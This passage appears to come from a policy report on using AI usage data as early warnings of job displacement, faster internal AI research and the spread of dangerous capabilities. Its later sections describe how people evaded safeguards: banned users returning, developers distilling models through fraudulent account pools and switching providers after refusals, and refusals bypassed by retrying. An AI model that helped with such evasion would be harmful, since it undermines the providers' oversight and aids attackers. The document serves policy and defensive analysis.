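Studies from France and Canada make it harder still to read a rise in AI use as a sign of job losses. The Banque de France (2026) found in a survey of euro-area firms that, in manufacturing and services, those that use AI more intensively tend to expect faster employment growth. This may be because successful firms buy more of everything, including AI. Even so, an agency that treated high AI use as a warning would have flagged some of the firms most likely to hire. French firms are less optimistic about the longer term. In a survey of about 7,000 of them in early 2026, Genre and Parpais found that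 they expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over three years.

*Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from France's treasury (DG Trésor), is more cautious about the effects so far, concluding that studies cannot yet determine the total effect. It reports a slowdown in the employment of young workers, and adds that companies sometimes use AI as a cover for layoffs made for other reasons.

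Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. The Bank of Canada, however, found a higher risk of unemployment in exposed occupations. Like the American researchers, it traced this to difficulty finding work and found little difference in how often people lost or left jobs. But it found that the increase began in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so AI chatbots can't explain all of it. CSLS's *The Weakest Link*, a report on young Canadians' job prospects, attributes part of the problem to a slowing economy.

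Programming may be an exception. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* cites Statistics Canada's finding that almost 90 percent of firms that adopted AI reported no change in employment, but also that hiring for coding-intensive roles has fallen a lot. Programming is the largest use in most records of AI at work, so heavy use and weak hiring have occurred together. But this is only one occupation, and technology companies had other reasons to stop hiring after the pandemic.

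### Token growth and stock returns

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) uses token records to predict later outcomes. It analyzes 380 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter between January 2024 and April 2026.

1. They calculated the weekly growth of tokens, dollars spent and active users, and combined the three into one series, the AI factor.
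2. For each listed company, they estimated how closely its share price moved with that factor. They call this the company's AI beta.
3. They sorted the companies into five groups by AI beta.
4. They compared the groups' later returns.

The group with the highest betas earned 60.4 basis points (0.604 percent) a week more than the group with the lowest, or about 31 percent a year before compounding. The difference was still 34.3 basis points excluding the weeks when leading companies released new models, and 35 using betas estimated while controlling for semiconductor stocks. Token growth therefore seems to have contained some information that investors had not already taken from the chip boom.

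This tests what investors expect companies to earn. A retailer's shares can rise because investors think AI will let it employ fewer people, pay less for software or sell more goods, and if it sells more, it might hire. The AI beta links the retailer's share price to worldwide growth in OpenRouter's traffic, not to the retailer's own use of AI, so a company that had never bought a token could have a high beta.

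Borri and colleagues distinguish their measure from a forecast of labor displacement. When they converted companies' betas into scores for occupations, existing measures of AI exposure explained less than 2 percent of the variation in those scores. They also suggest the high returns could reflect investors changing their minds during the sample period about which firms would gain from AI. The 28 months they studied covered a single boom, and the strategy might do badly in a slump.

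### Inference spending as a share of wages

Tokens and dollars are hard to interpret without something to compare them with. For automation, the natural comparison is what a sector pays its workers. Suppose a day's work costs an employer $400, and AI can do the same work for $20. AI then costs 5 percent as much as a person, so a sector that spent 5 percent of its wage bill on inference could buy as much work as all its employees do. More generally,

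work AI could do, as a share of the sector's work = (inference spending / wages) / (AI's cost / a person's cost).

| AI's cost for a $400 day's work | Spending that could buy all the sector's work | Work that spending of 1% of wages could buy |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 50% of wages | 2% |
| $20 | 5% of wages | 20% |
| $2 | 0.5% of wages | 200% |
| $0.40 | 0.1% of wages | 1,000% |

AI spending could reach a dangerous level and still look small in the sector's accounts. If it rose from 1 to 5 percent of the wage bill, for example, a finance director might reasonably consider it a minor expense.

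The $20 is probably too high for tokens alone. SemiAnalysis says a basic will costs $150 from a lawyer and 50 cents from AI, or 0.3 percent as much. The ratio is 0.1 percent for its literature review example and for a $10,000 human resources service that a firm could replace with $10 of tokens. At those ratios, a $400 day's work would cost between 40 cents and $1.33. These examples are only illustrative, and they involve work that suits language models especially well. They also compare the cost of tokens with the price a customer pays, which for a law firm covers rent and profit as well as wages.

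Checking the work can easily cost more than the tokens. If an employee costs $400 for an eight-hour day, 24 minutes of their time costs $20. If AI does a day's work for $1 and the employee checks it in 24 minutes, the total is $21, of which less than 5 percent is inference. So $20 is a believable total, but most of it would appear in the firm's accounts as wages. Large-scale automation could then happen with inference spending far below 5 percent of wages, and that spending would hardly change if the firm stopped checking.

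The ratio works less well in the other direction. *The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) values the American labor market at $9.4 trillion. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion is equivalent to $68 billion a year, or 0.7 percent of that. At $20 a day, this could buy about 14 percent of all the work Americans do. Chopra and colleagues estimate that current AI is technically able to perform skills worth 11.7 percent of wages, and SemiAnalysis puts the labor cost of tasks that AI could substantially assist or automate at $1.5 trillion, or 16 percent. One company's revenue would already be enough to replace people in most or all of that work, but payroll records show no replacement on that scale.

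Some of Anthropic's revenue comes from other countries, but that can't explain such a large difference. Customers must be spending most of the money on something other than replacing American workers, such as help for people who keep their jobs, failed attempts and new work. SemiAnalysis sees anecdotal signs that new work makes up a large part of token spending. Like SemiAnalysis, Chopra and colleagues state that their exposure figures are not estimates of lost jobs.

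The ratio is therefore an upper limit on how much work AI could have taken over. It should be more useful for a narrow occupation where someone also counts the output. If insurers' spending on AI for claims handling rose from 0.1 to 0.5 percent of claims handlers' wages while the number of claims stayed the same, the increase would be unlikely to come from new work. The warning threshold would also have to fall as AI got cheaper. If AI's cost fell 13-fold in a year, as it did on average in Roodman and Bye's benchmarks, a threshold of 5 percent of wages would have to drop to 0.4 percent.

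### Bottlenecks could delay the effect for years

If AI can do nine of a job's ten tasks, the employer may still need a person for the tenth. Massenkoff and McCrory cite work by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb on "O-ring" jobs, in which each task is worth little unless someone does all the others well. Employment in such jobs might not fall until AI can do every task. AI use could then rise for years without affecting employment, and the ministry's alarm would look false for most of that time. As a precedent, a well-known study classed about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable to offshoring, but a decade later most of those jobs had grown healthily.

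Human attention is a bottleneck even at companies that want to automate. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half the work week to read everything their Claude agents write. Laws and insurance can be just as restrictive outside software, as they have been for self-driving cars.

A delay of this kind gives a government more time to prepare. Training programs and changes to unemployment insurance can take years to set up, so it would help to know which occupations already use AI for most of their tasks. But usage data would be least informative at the end of the delay. If a regulator allowed insurers to settle claims without human review, the insurers could stop human checks within weeks, with little change in their token use. A ministry could use the records to identify occupations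 where a small change in rules or reliability could have a large effect, but not to predict when that change will happen. It would also have to watch regulation and hiring.

### Hiring may fall before use rises

Employers can also act on what they expect AI to do. PwC's global chairman said the firm had dropped a plan to hire 100,000 people by 2026 because of AI, Gizmodo reports, and the heads of Shopify and Duolingo have told staff to consider AI before hiring. If enough companies freeze hiring before their AI use grows much, the usage records will lag behind the event they are supposed to predict. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list anticipation among the reasons it is hard to compare firms that adopt AI with firms that don't.

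Anthropic's workforce shows how an alarm with a badly chosen threshold could miss early signs of automation. *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that entry-level staff fell from nearly 30 percent of the company's technical hires to 9 percent after March 2025, and that its AI agents began working more hours than its employees in May 2026. An alarm set to go off when agents' hours overtook employees' would have come 14 months after the entry-level share began to fall. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026, agents working interactively with staff were logging six times as many hours as employees, so an alarm based on rapid growth would probably have worked better. Outside researchers have questioned the motives behind the company's account, which it published shortly before its planned stock-market listing.

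Usage records would still help after a hiring freeze, because they could show whether AI was a likely cause. Suppose two insurers stop hiring and both cite AI. The first has tripled the number of claims its model handles, and the second has barely used its account. The first probably won't need to hire for those jobs again. The second may be short of money, or may have to resume hiring if the AI it expected doesn't work.

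## AI use inside AI companies as a warning of faster AI progress

Providers' customer records don't show how AI companies use AI in their own research, because nobody buys that inference. This application may matter more than any other, since faster AI research makes other events happen sooner. Suppose AI agents let a company do two years of research in one. An ability that was two years away, such as reliable claims handling without human checks, would then arrive in one year. A retraining program that takes 18 months to set up would be ready six months after the ability arrived, instead of six months before.

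AI companies can also use their strongest models before anyone else can buy them. Mink, writing for The Rundown AI, notes that early access gives them time to work out how to use a model for research, and large inference budgets let them do so at scale. A count of customers' tokens can include use of a new model only once it is on sale.

The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds the next one faster. OpenAI conceded in September 2026 that it did not yet know how to reach this point safely (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic thinks that it and other AI companies should plan for slowing down together in case models start to develop the next generation themselves, according to *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Such a plan would need a measurement that shows when models have started to do this.

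### Separating research inference from experiments

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to test a new way of filtering training data. The agent reads the company's code, writes a script, starts a small training run and summarizes the results, using 5 million tokens. At 51 cents per million, the price in OpenRouter's example of a typical agent, the tokens cost $2.55. The training run uses 64 chips for ten hours, which costs $1,600 at a rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour. The agent does most of the work a person would once have done, but its inference accounts for less than 0.2 percent of the total cost.

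A company's total research computation is a poor measure of how much research its agents do, because it depends mostly on how many chips the company owns and how large its experiments are.

Counting every token inside the company would not work either, because the count would include the trial answers a model writes during training, which are inference but not delegated research. A useful record would have separate entries for agents working on research, for inference during training, and for experiments and training runs.

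### OpenAI's figures

AI companies have begun to publish some figures on their own AI use, although *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) still described the work as secretive in October. OpenAI has published the most. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) values researchers' use of coding agents at the prices outside customers would pay. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. "Researcher" here includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the researchers' working time, but by mid-August agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday.

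OpenAI published new figures in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). In October the median was $2,400 a day, 62 percent above September, and the 90th percentile was $23,000, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Running time had reached 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The median's rise from September to October, equivalent to doubling about every six weeks, was somewhat slower than the monthly doubling that Emberson found for Epoch AI in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

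These increases are large, but OpenAI cautions that the dollar values can rise because researchers do more, because they switch to more expensive models, or because the models and the software around them behave differently. Higher prices can't explain the whole increase, since token counts have also risen steeply. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) found that OpenAI's median researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. Output tokens exclude the text that agents reread, which is a large source of inflation in total token counts. OpenAI reports increases of 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in its legal department over the same period, so use grew fastest in research.

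Even so, research use would be hard to find in a company's total. The October median ($2,400 a day) and 90th percentile ($23,000) imply an average of at least $3,260 per researcher per day, counting a tenth of researchers at $23,000 and another 40 percent at $2,400. For 1,000 researchers working 250 days a year, that comes to about $800 million at list prices. At a company with sales like Anthropic's, about $68 billion a year at the third-quarter rate, that would equal little more than 1 percent of sales.

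OpenAI has also sorted its agents' tokens by task, the kind of breakdown an early warning would need. It used Epoch AI's division of AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running experiments, analyzing results and communicating them. In January, most of the tokens went into research and infrastructure code. By August, every category had grown, especially technical help and the monitoring of training runs. High-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of the tokens.

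An agent that chooses research directions is closer to replacing a researcher than one that fixes code, but the share of tokens spent on planning is a poor measure of how much agents direct research. An agent might need 2,000 tokens to recommend dropping a line of research and 20 million to write the code for its replacement. Agents could therefore make most of a company's research decisions while planning remained a tiny share of tokens. Counting decisions and recording who made each one would show the change much better.

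### How often agents finish the job

OpenAI estimates how often agents complete research tasks without human help. An AI classifier reads the record of each session, judges whether the agent succeeded, and estimates how long the task would have taken a person. For tasks of two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Between August 1 and October 18, the rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but 25 percent for writing the code that runs models for users.

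The success rate can rise because researchers get better at choosing which tasks to delegate. Suppose they delegated only two kinds of task, and agents succeeded at 79 percent of monitoring tasks and 25 percent of tasks involving serving code. If monitoring grew from 10 to 40 percent of the tasks, the overall success rate would rise from 30 to 47 percent even if the agents had not improved. OpenAI acknowledges that the mix of tasks may have changed. It could correct for this by publishing the success rate for a fixed mix.

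The gap between 79 and 25 percent could also affect the pace of research. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. Computing power is another constraint. Agents can write experiments much faster than people can, but the company may not have enough chips to run them all.

OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up to keep their agents. The median respondent would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount or 30 percent of its compute. Taken literally, the first answer means that six people with agents get as much done as ten without, so agents make a team about 1.7 times as productive. But the questions were hypothetical, and the respondents use the tools every day and would not actually lose any colleagues. In interviews, researchers criticized the agents' judgment and complained about "AI slop."

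### Anthropic's estimate and METR's assessment

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. According to The Rundown AI, "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision, and the estimate weights tasks by human working time. A ten-hour task therefore counts ten times as much as a one-hour task, however many tokens each takes, so token inflation does not affect the estimate.

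Claude supplied some of the ratings, which is a weakness because a newer version might give the same session a higher rating. That could raise the index even if the work had not changed. Anthropic could test for this by having people rate a random sample of sessions each month, or by having one fixed version of Claude rate old and new sessions together.

Neither company's estimate shows whether models are improving faster. METR, which measures how long a task AI can complete, examined that question in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5. With access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had recently been improving on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most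 of the increase.

Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. Outsiders therefore can't check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusion. The claim about causes most needs checking, because there was no controlled experiment and a company can also improve its models faster by buying more chips or hiring more people. The result also covers only tasks with clear goals, and progress on open-ended research could be slower.

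A simple calculation suggests that Claude's 26 percent share alone can't account for METR's estimate of 1.9. Suppose research consists of steps done one after another, and AI makes a share *s* of the work instantaneous without speeding up the rest. Research then goes 1 / (1 − *s*) times as fast, which is 1.35 times for *s* = 0.26. Reaching 1.9 would take a share of 47 percent. Claude probably also speeds up a lot of the work that people lead, and Anthropic may have gained from having more computing power. A warning system that tracked only the work AI leads could underestimate the acceleration.

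### Whether use rises before progress does

OpenAI sorts its November measures into inputs, process and outputs. Agent use is an input, while the outputs include lines of code, experiments and an index of model capabilities. Of these outputs, only the capability index measures AI progress itself. More code does not necessarily mean better research, and OpenAI notes that experiments per researcher rose while its supply of chips was also growing.

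| Measure | What kind of measure it is | Published change |
|---|---|---|
| Median agent use at OpenAI, at list prices | Input | Over $600 a day in mid-August to $2,400 in October 2026 |
| Agent workdays at OpenAI | Input | 3.1 per human workday in mid-August; 5.7 per researcher in October |
| Work led by Claude at Anthropic | Share of work delegated | Under 1% in February to 26% in August |
| Unaided success on two- to four-hour tasks at OpenAI | Result for single tasks | 23% in March to 46% in October |
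| Pace of improvement in Anthropic's models | Result for research as a whole | 1.9 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025 |

The third premise requires the inputs to rise before progress speeds up, and the published figures don't establish that they did. At OpenAI, agent use and success rates rose over the same months, and the higher success rates may have caused the increase in use, since people delegate more to a tool that works. At Anthropic, Claude's share rose between February and August 2026, but METR's published result doesn't identify the month in which progress sped up, so the speedup could have come before most of that rise.

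OpenAI's interviewees gave one hint of a lag between internal AI use and the release of a better model. They credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. A developer has to test such an insight, include it in a large training run and evaluate the model before anyone outside can see the effect. Agent use in the design phase should therefore rise some months before a better model appears. A record of internal use could give a usefully earlier warning than the release, even if it gave no earlier warning than the company's own tests.

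Those internal tests are a strong alternative to usage records because a company can evaluate its models every week and measure directly whether they are improving faster. For a regulator with access to both, usage records would mainly help explain a change in the pace of progress and show whether it was likely to continue.

### When a company keeps more capacity for itself

Imagine an AI company with 1 million chips. It uses 600,000 to serve customers, 300,000 for training and experiments, and 100,000 to run research agents. Its agents become so good that it moves 150,000 chips from serving customers to research. It raises prices and limits each customer's usage. Suppose each chip processes the same number of tokens in either use, and other providers' traffic stays the same.

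| Tokens a day | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The company's customers | 60 trillion | 45 trillion |
| Other providers' customers | 180 trillion | 180 trillion |
| Market-wide index of customers' use | 240 trillion | 225 trillion |
| The company's research agents | 10 trillion | 25 trillion |
| Total, including research agents | 250 trillion | 250 trillion |

The company has increased its research agents' work 2.5-fold, but the market-wide index falls by 6 percent, so an analyst might reasonably conclude that demand for AI is weakening. If the customers moved to other providers with spare capacity, the index would not change. SeedAI's proposed index would have this problem, because it adds up the tokens of business customers.

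Adding the company's own use to the total doesn't help, because the total is 250 trillion in both cases. Filing that use under the company's industry code would be worse, because it would look like a boom in AI use among software publishers. Estimates based on chips or electricity wouldn't change either, because all the chips were busy before and after. Only a separate entry for research agents would show the change.

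Something similar happened on a small scale inside OpenAI's research department. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and it restricted research on the model to more secure systems. In the following week, the chips assigned to Astra-class models in the workloads it analyzed fell by 59.2 percent, while those assigned to other models rose by 17.2 percent. The increase offset about 85 percent of the decline, and together these figures imply that the total fell by about 2 percent. The chips moved between research projects, not from customers to research, but the case shows how quickly a company can reassign computation with little change in the total.

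A company would lose revenue by turning customers away, so a shift as large as the imagined one may be unlikely. It would lose less revenue by giving all its new chips to research and keeping customers' capacity constant. In a market growing several-fold a year, this would look like a period of slow growth, which could have many ordinary causes.

### What current rules require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) comes closest to covering internal use. As passed in 2025, it requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. But the law defines catastrophic risk as mass casualties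 or billion-dollar damage, so a company whose agents did 80 percent of its research could comply without reporting that figure. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices in implementing the law to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to resemble the California law, is due to take effect in January 2027. It too focuses on safety frameworks and incidents, and doesn't require companies to measure research automation.

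In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models depend mainly on whether they have placed a model on the market. One of the act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, excludes models used for purely internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer could argue that this excludes an unreleased model used only for research, though a regulator could reply that the research is essential to the developer's next product. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to assess serious risks throughout a model's life, but the code doesn't require them to report the share of their research that AI does.

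No US federal statute requires such reporting. In June, a White House executive order on advanced AI, a bipartisan draft bill and OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework all appeared at about the same time (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws 2026) reports that the White House later reached an accord with six developers, and that it may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. In November, the Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* called on Congress to act on automated AI research.

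### A proposal for quarterly filings

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has proposed that AI developers regularly report to the federal government on research automation. The proposal, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, would apply to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year, which would cover only a handful of companies. DiMolfetta (2026) notes in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that the proposal would give Washington a closer look at AI's role in developing new models.

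The schedule follows the one that US securities law sets for listed companies. Each developer would file every quarter, and within four business days of discovering a material change in how far it has automated its research. The filings would contain:

- the share of computation devoted to autonomous work in each of four broad categories of research activity
- the state of human review, including the share of the agents' output that a person examined
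- the company's own estimates, such as the number of researcher-hours the agents' work is worth, as a supplement only.

ARI also sets out a test of whether human oversight is meaningful. Its criteria include whether people can stop an agent's output before it enters the company's wider research, and whether the output arrives slowly enough for a supervisor to assess each action. Some companies might already struggle with this, judging by Wilmers and colleagues' estimate of how long Anthropic's staff would need to read their agents' output.

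The filings would be confidential and exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The public would see only an annual government summary across companies and summaries of the category on safety, evaluation and oversight. A company could face penalties for knowingly false statements, but not for a truthful disclosure alone. OpenAI instead wants a rule requiring companies, including itself, to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement.

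ARI's filings would show the hypothetical shift of 150,000 chips as a rise in research agents' share of the company's computation from 10 to 25 percent. The government would learn of it within days if that counted as a material change. But the reported share would depend on how autonomous work is defined and measured, which ARI leaves to regulators. Suppose the agent that tested the data filter had thought of the experiment and started it without approval. Autonomous work would account for less than 0.2 percent of the project's resources if only the agent's tokens count, but 100 percent if the training run counts too. The filings should also include absolute amounts, because agents' share can fall even as they do more work if the company buys chips for other purposes or inference becomes more efficient.

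Regulators would also have to decide what counts as a material change. If they chose a 25 percent increase in agent use, a company whose agent use grew as fast as OpenAI's did between September and October would have to file about every two weeks. A much higher threshold would avoid this, but the government would then rely more on the quarterly reports, and agent use growing at that pace would more than quadruple in a quarter. A threshold based on the share of work that agents lead, or on a fall in human review, would probably produce fewer, more useful filings.

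People also disagree about which companies such a rule should cover. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a broad definition of frontier models would burden developers of fairly harmless ones. ARI accepts that training compute is an imperfect guide and wants regulators to review the threshold regularly, since better methods may let a smaller training run match today's best models. A company whose agents made its research more efficient could then fall below the threshold, even though the filings are meant to reveal such gains.

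Some investors and founders oppose any new rules. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* found many of them pleased with the White House's hands-off approach in October. A more specific objection is that the filings would gather several companies' research secrets in one place. Anthropic's redactions show how sensitive it considers this information, and a leak could speed up the competitors that governments would use the filings to monitor. ARI proposes security controls suited to information this sensitive. Reporting fewer details would reduce the risk further. For example, a regulator could learn that agents' share of research had doubled without learning what the agents had discovered.

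## AI use as a warning that dangerous capabilities are spreading

Rapid automation and faster AI research involve large amounts of AI use, but misuse may involve very little. A few people could get AI help with a serious cyberattack, or with experiments on a dangerous virus, using fewer tokens than one insurance office uses on claims in a month.

A government also has to decide which kind of spread to look for: more people attempting hazardous tasks, more people able to complete them, or the ability moving into open-weight models. If a thousand novices ask a model to help them break into a bank's network and it refuses every time, only attempts have risen. If one criminal with a set of AI agents can now do what used to take ten skilled people, ability has risen, even if the number of attempts is unchanged. If a rival developer copies the model and publishes the copy's weights, attempts and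 ability may both rise later, and the original provider will have no records of how the copy is used.

### Why total volume is a weak signal

Suppose ten groups each use 50 million tokens on a misuse project on the same day, through one provider that handles 10 trillion tokens a day. Their combined 500 million tokens would be 0.005 percent of that day's traffic. If ordinary traffic varies by 1 percent from day to day, that variation is 200 times as large as the ten projects' combined use. At their October 2026 rate, Google's APIs would process 500 million tokens in about one second.

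Fifty million tokens is enough for a substantial attempt at a cyberattack. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute tested models on a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens, which cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the spending would be as hard to notice as the token use. A real attack might take more tokens, because the simulated network had no active defenders.

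Automation is easier to see in usage data than a cyberattack because its effects depend on heavy use, while a single cyberattack can do great damage. A thousand claims offices that each used 2 billion tokens a month would account for only about 0.7 percent of this provider's traffic, but they could easily make up most of the traffic in a category for insurance claims.

Sorting conversations by task is less helpful for detecting misuse. Suppose a provider has 100 million conversations a day, and 1,000 of them involve serious misuse. A classifier that catches 95 percent of these and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others would produce 950 correct flags and about 100,000 wrong ones. Published tables of AI use might not show misuse, since companies leave out rare tasks to protect privacy.

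### What providers learn from individual accounts

Providers can learn much more by investigating individual requests and looking for links between accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, fraud and biological research.

In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could have made a virus more dangerous. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and later sent other companies' models prompts that Claude would refuse. Token counts would not have revealed this group of users, which investigators found through a single blocked request.

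Such users' intentions are much harder to determine. Anthropic does not assert that these scientists meant harm. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Repeating the search every month with the same method would give a rough measure of interest in hazardous work, but not of ability. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about bird flu, but the classifiers kept this work on Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. Another user had a stronger model draft an entire grant application on a different family of viruses in about an hour. The first researcher probably got less scientific help despite using Claude more.

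Cyberattacks leave a fuller record, because agents often carry out the attacks themselves. In one case, criminals broke into a software company and extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic believes campaigns like those in its report would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. Such cases are direct evidence that more people can complete attacks, but they give little warning of any single attack. One of the breaches went from first access to bulk theft within hours, so a provider would have to respond the same day.

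The best attempt to measure a trend in ability is Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), which covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Analysts compared each account's activity with a standard database of attackers' techniques and gave the account a risk score. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second.

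A rise that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the accounts were not a random sample. They included only those that Anthropic had caught and could describe in enough detail. If its investigators got better at finding serious attackers, the share would rise even if attackers had not changed. The study also found that the number of techniques an attacker uses is no longer a good sign of skill. The least skilled attackers used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20, because AI can now supply techniques that a person hasn't learned. Anthropic considers the software that attackers build around the model a more lasting sign, since the most dangerous attackers connect the stages of an attack so that it runs with little human input.

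Some fraud does need high volume. In two weeks of April 2026, a network of dating apps used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas, which sent around 2.4 million messages to at least 25,000 people. Each conversation looked like ordinary roleplay, and only someone who examined the whole operation could see the deception.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A rival can distill a model without permission by sending it millions of prompts through false accounts and saving the answers. The copy usually lacks the original's safeguards. Anthropic's research suggests that the copy can also gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when few of the saved answers are about those subjects. A provider that classified the traffic as programming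 would miss this hazard, so it has to recognize that its model is being copied.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, and many of the prompts would have looked harmless on their own. Anthropic found the campaigns because similar prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from accounts with related timing, payment methods or network addresses.

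MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of those exchanges. Anthropic detected its campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so the records gave some lead time, although Anthropic does not say how much. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The largest known copying campaign involves Alibaba. Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. If each exchange used 10,000 tokens, the peak would have been about 30 billion tokens a day, or 0.3 percent of traffic at a provider handling 10 trillion a day, so even this campaign might not have stood out in the total. After Anthropic detected the campaign and banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly shifted its traffic to another pool.

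In June, Anthropic gave two US senators a much lower count of 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. The periods covered by the two counts overlap only partly. If the June figure was complete, Alibaba must have averaged about 2.2 million exchanges a day between June 5 and the end of July. That rate is possible given the reported peak, but investigators may instead have later found traffic they had missed. An agency tracking the campaign's growth would need to know which explanation is correct.

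Anthropic competes with these companies and has an interest in how governments treat them. In September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, supported the main claim in a joint advisory that named six developers that took billions of tokens from American models. Some of the advisory's details can't be right. For example, it lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, among the models that DeepSeek copied to train R1, which came out early that year.

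The case of Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, is the closest thing to a warning about a specific hazard. Before Zhipu released GLM-5.3, Anthropic saw the company trying to copy the hacking abilities of leading American models. Zhipu first tried Claude Fable, gave up because of the safeguards, and turned to another American developer's best model, using an older Claude mainly to grade the answers. By October 2026, GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Epoch AI's researchers also got it to turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each. Nobody outside Zhipu knows how much of this ability came from copying, but the activity in the providers' records came before the model's release.

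One provider may see only part of such a campaign. The NSA, CISA and FBI found that the developers spread their requests over several providers and platforms to avoid detection. The agencies advise companies to compare records and to watch for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, and for subscriptions with far more use than one person would need. The White House had already promised in April to share intelligence with American developers about foreign copying campaigns, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*.

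### After a developer releases the weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Users can also remove safeguards. AISI got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals by trying again a few times. An attacker who runs the model privately leaves no usage records with anyone.

The newest estimate, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* in October 2026, is that the best open-weight models are 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models at hacking. AISI's July estimate was 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well as a closed model from February 2026 on short hacking tasks and one from November 2025 on long simulated attacks.

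How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on what researchers test. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general ability for 2026 up to May. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers may be tuning open-weight models to public tests, which would make the longer figure more accurate. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it was released, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

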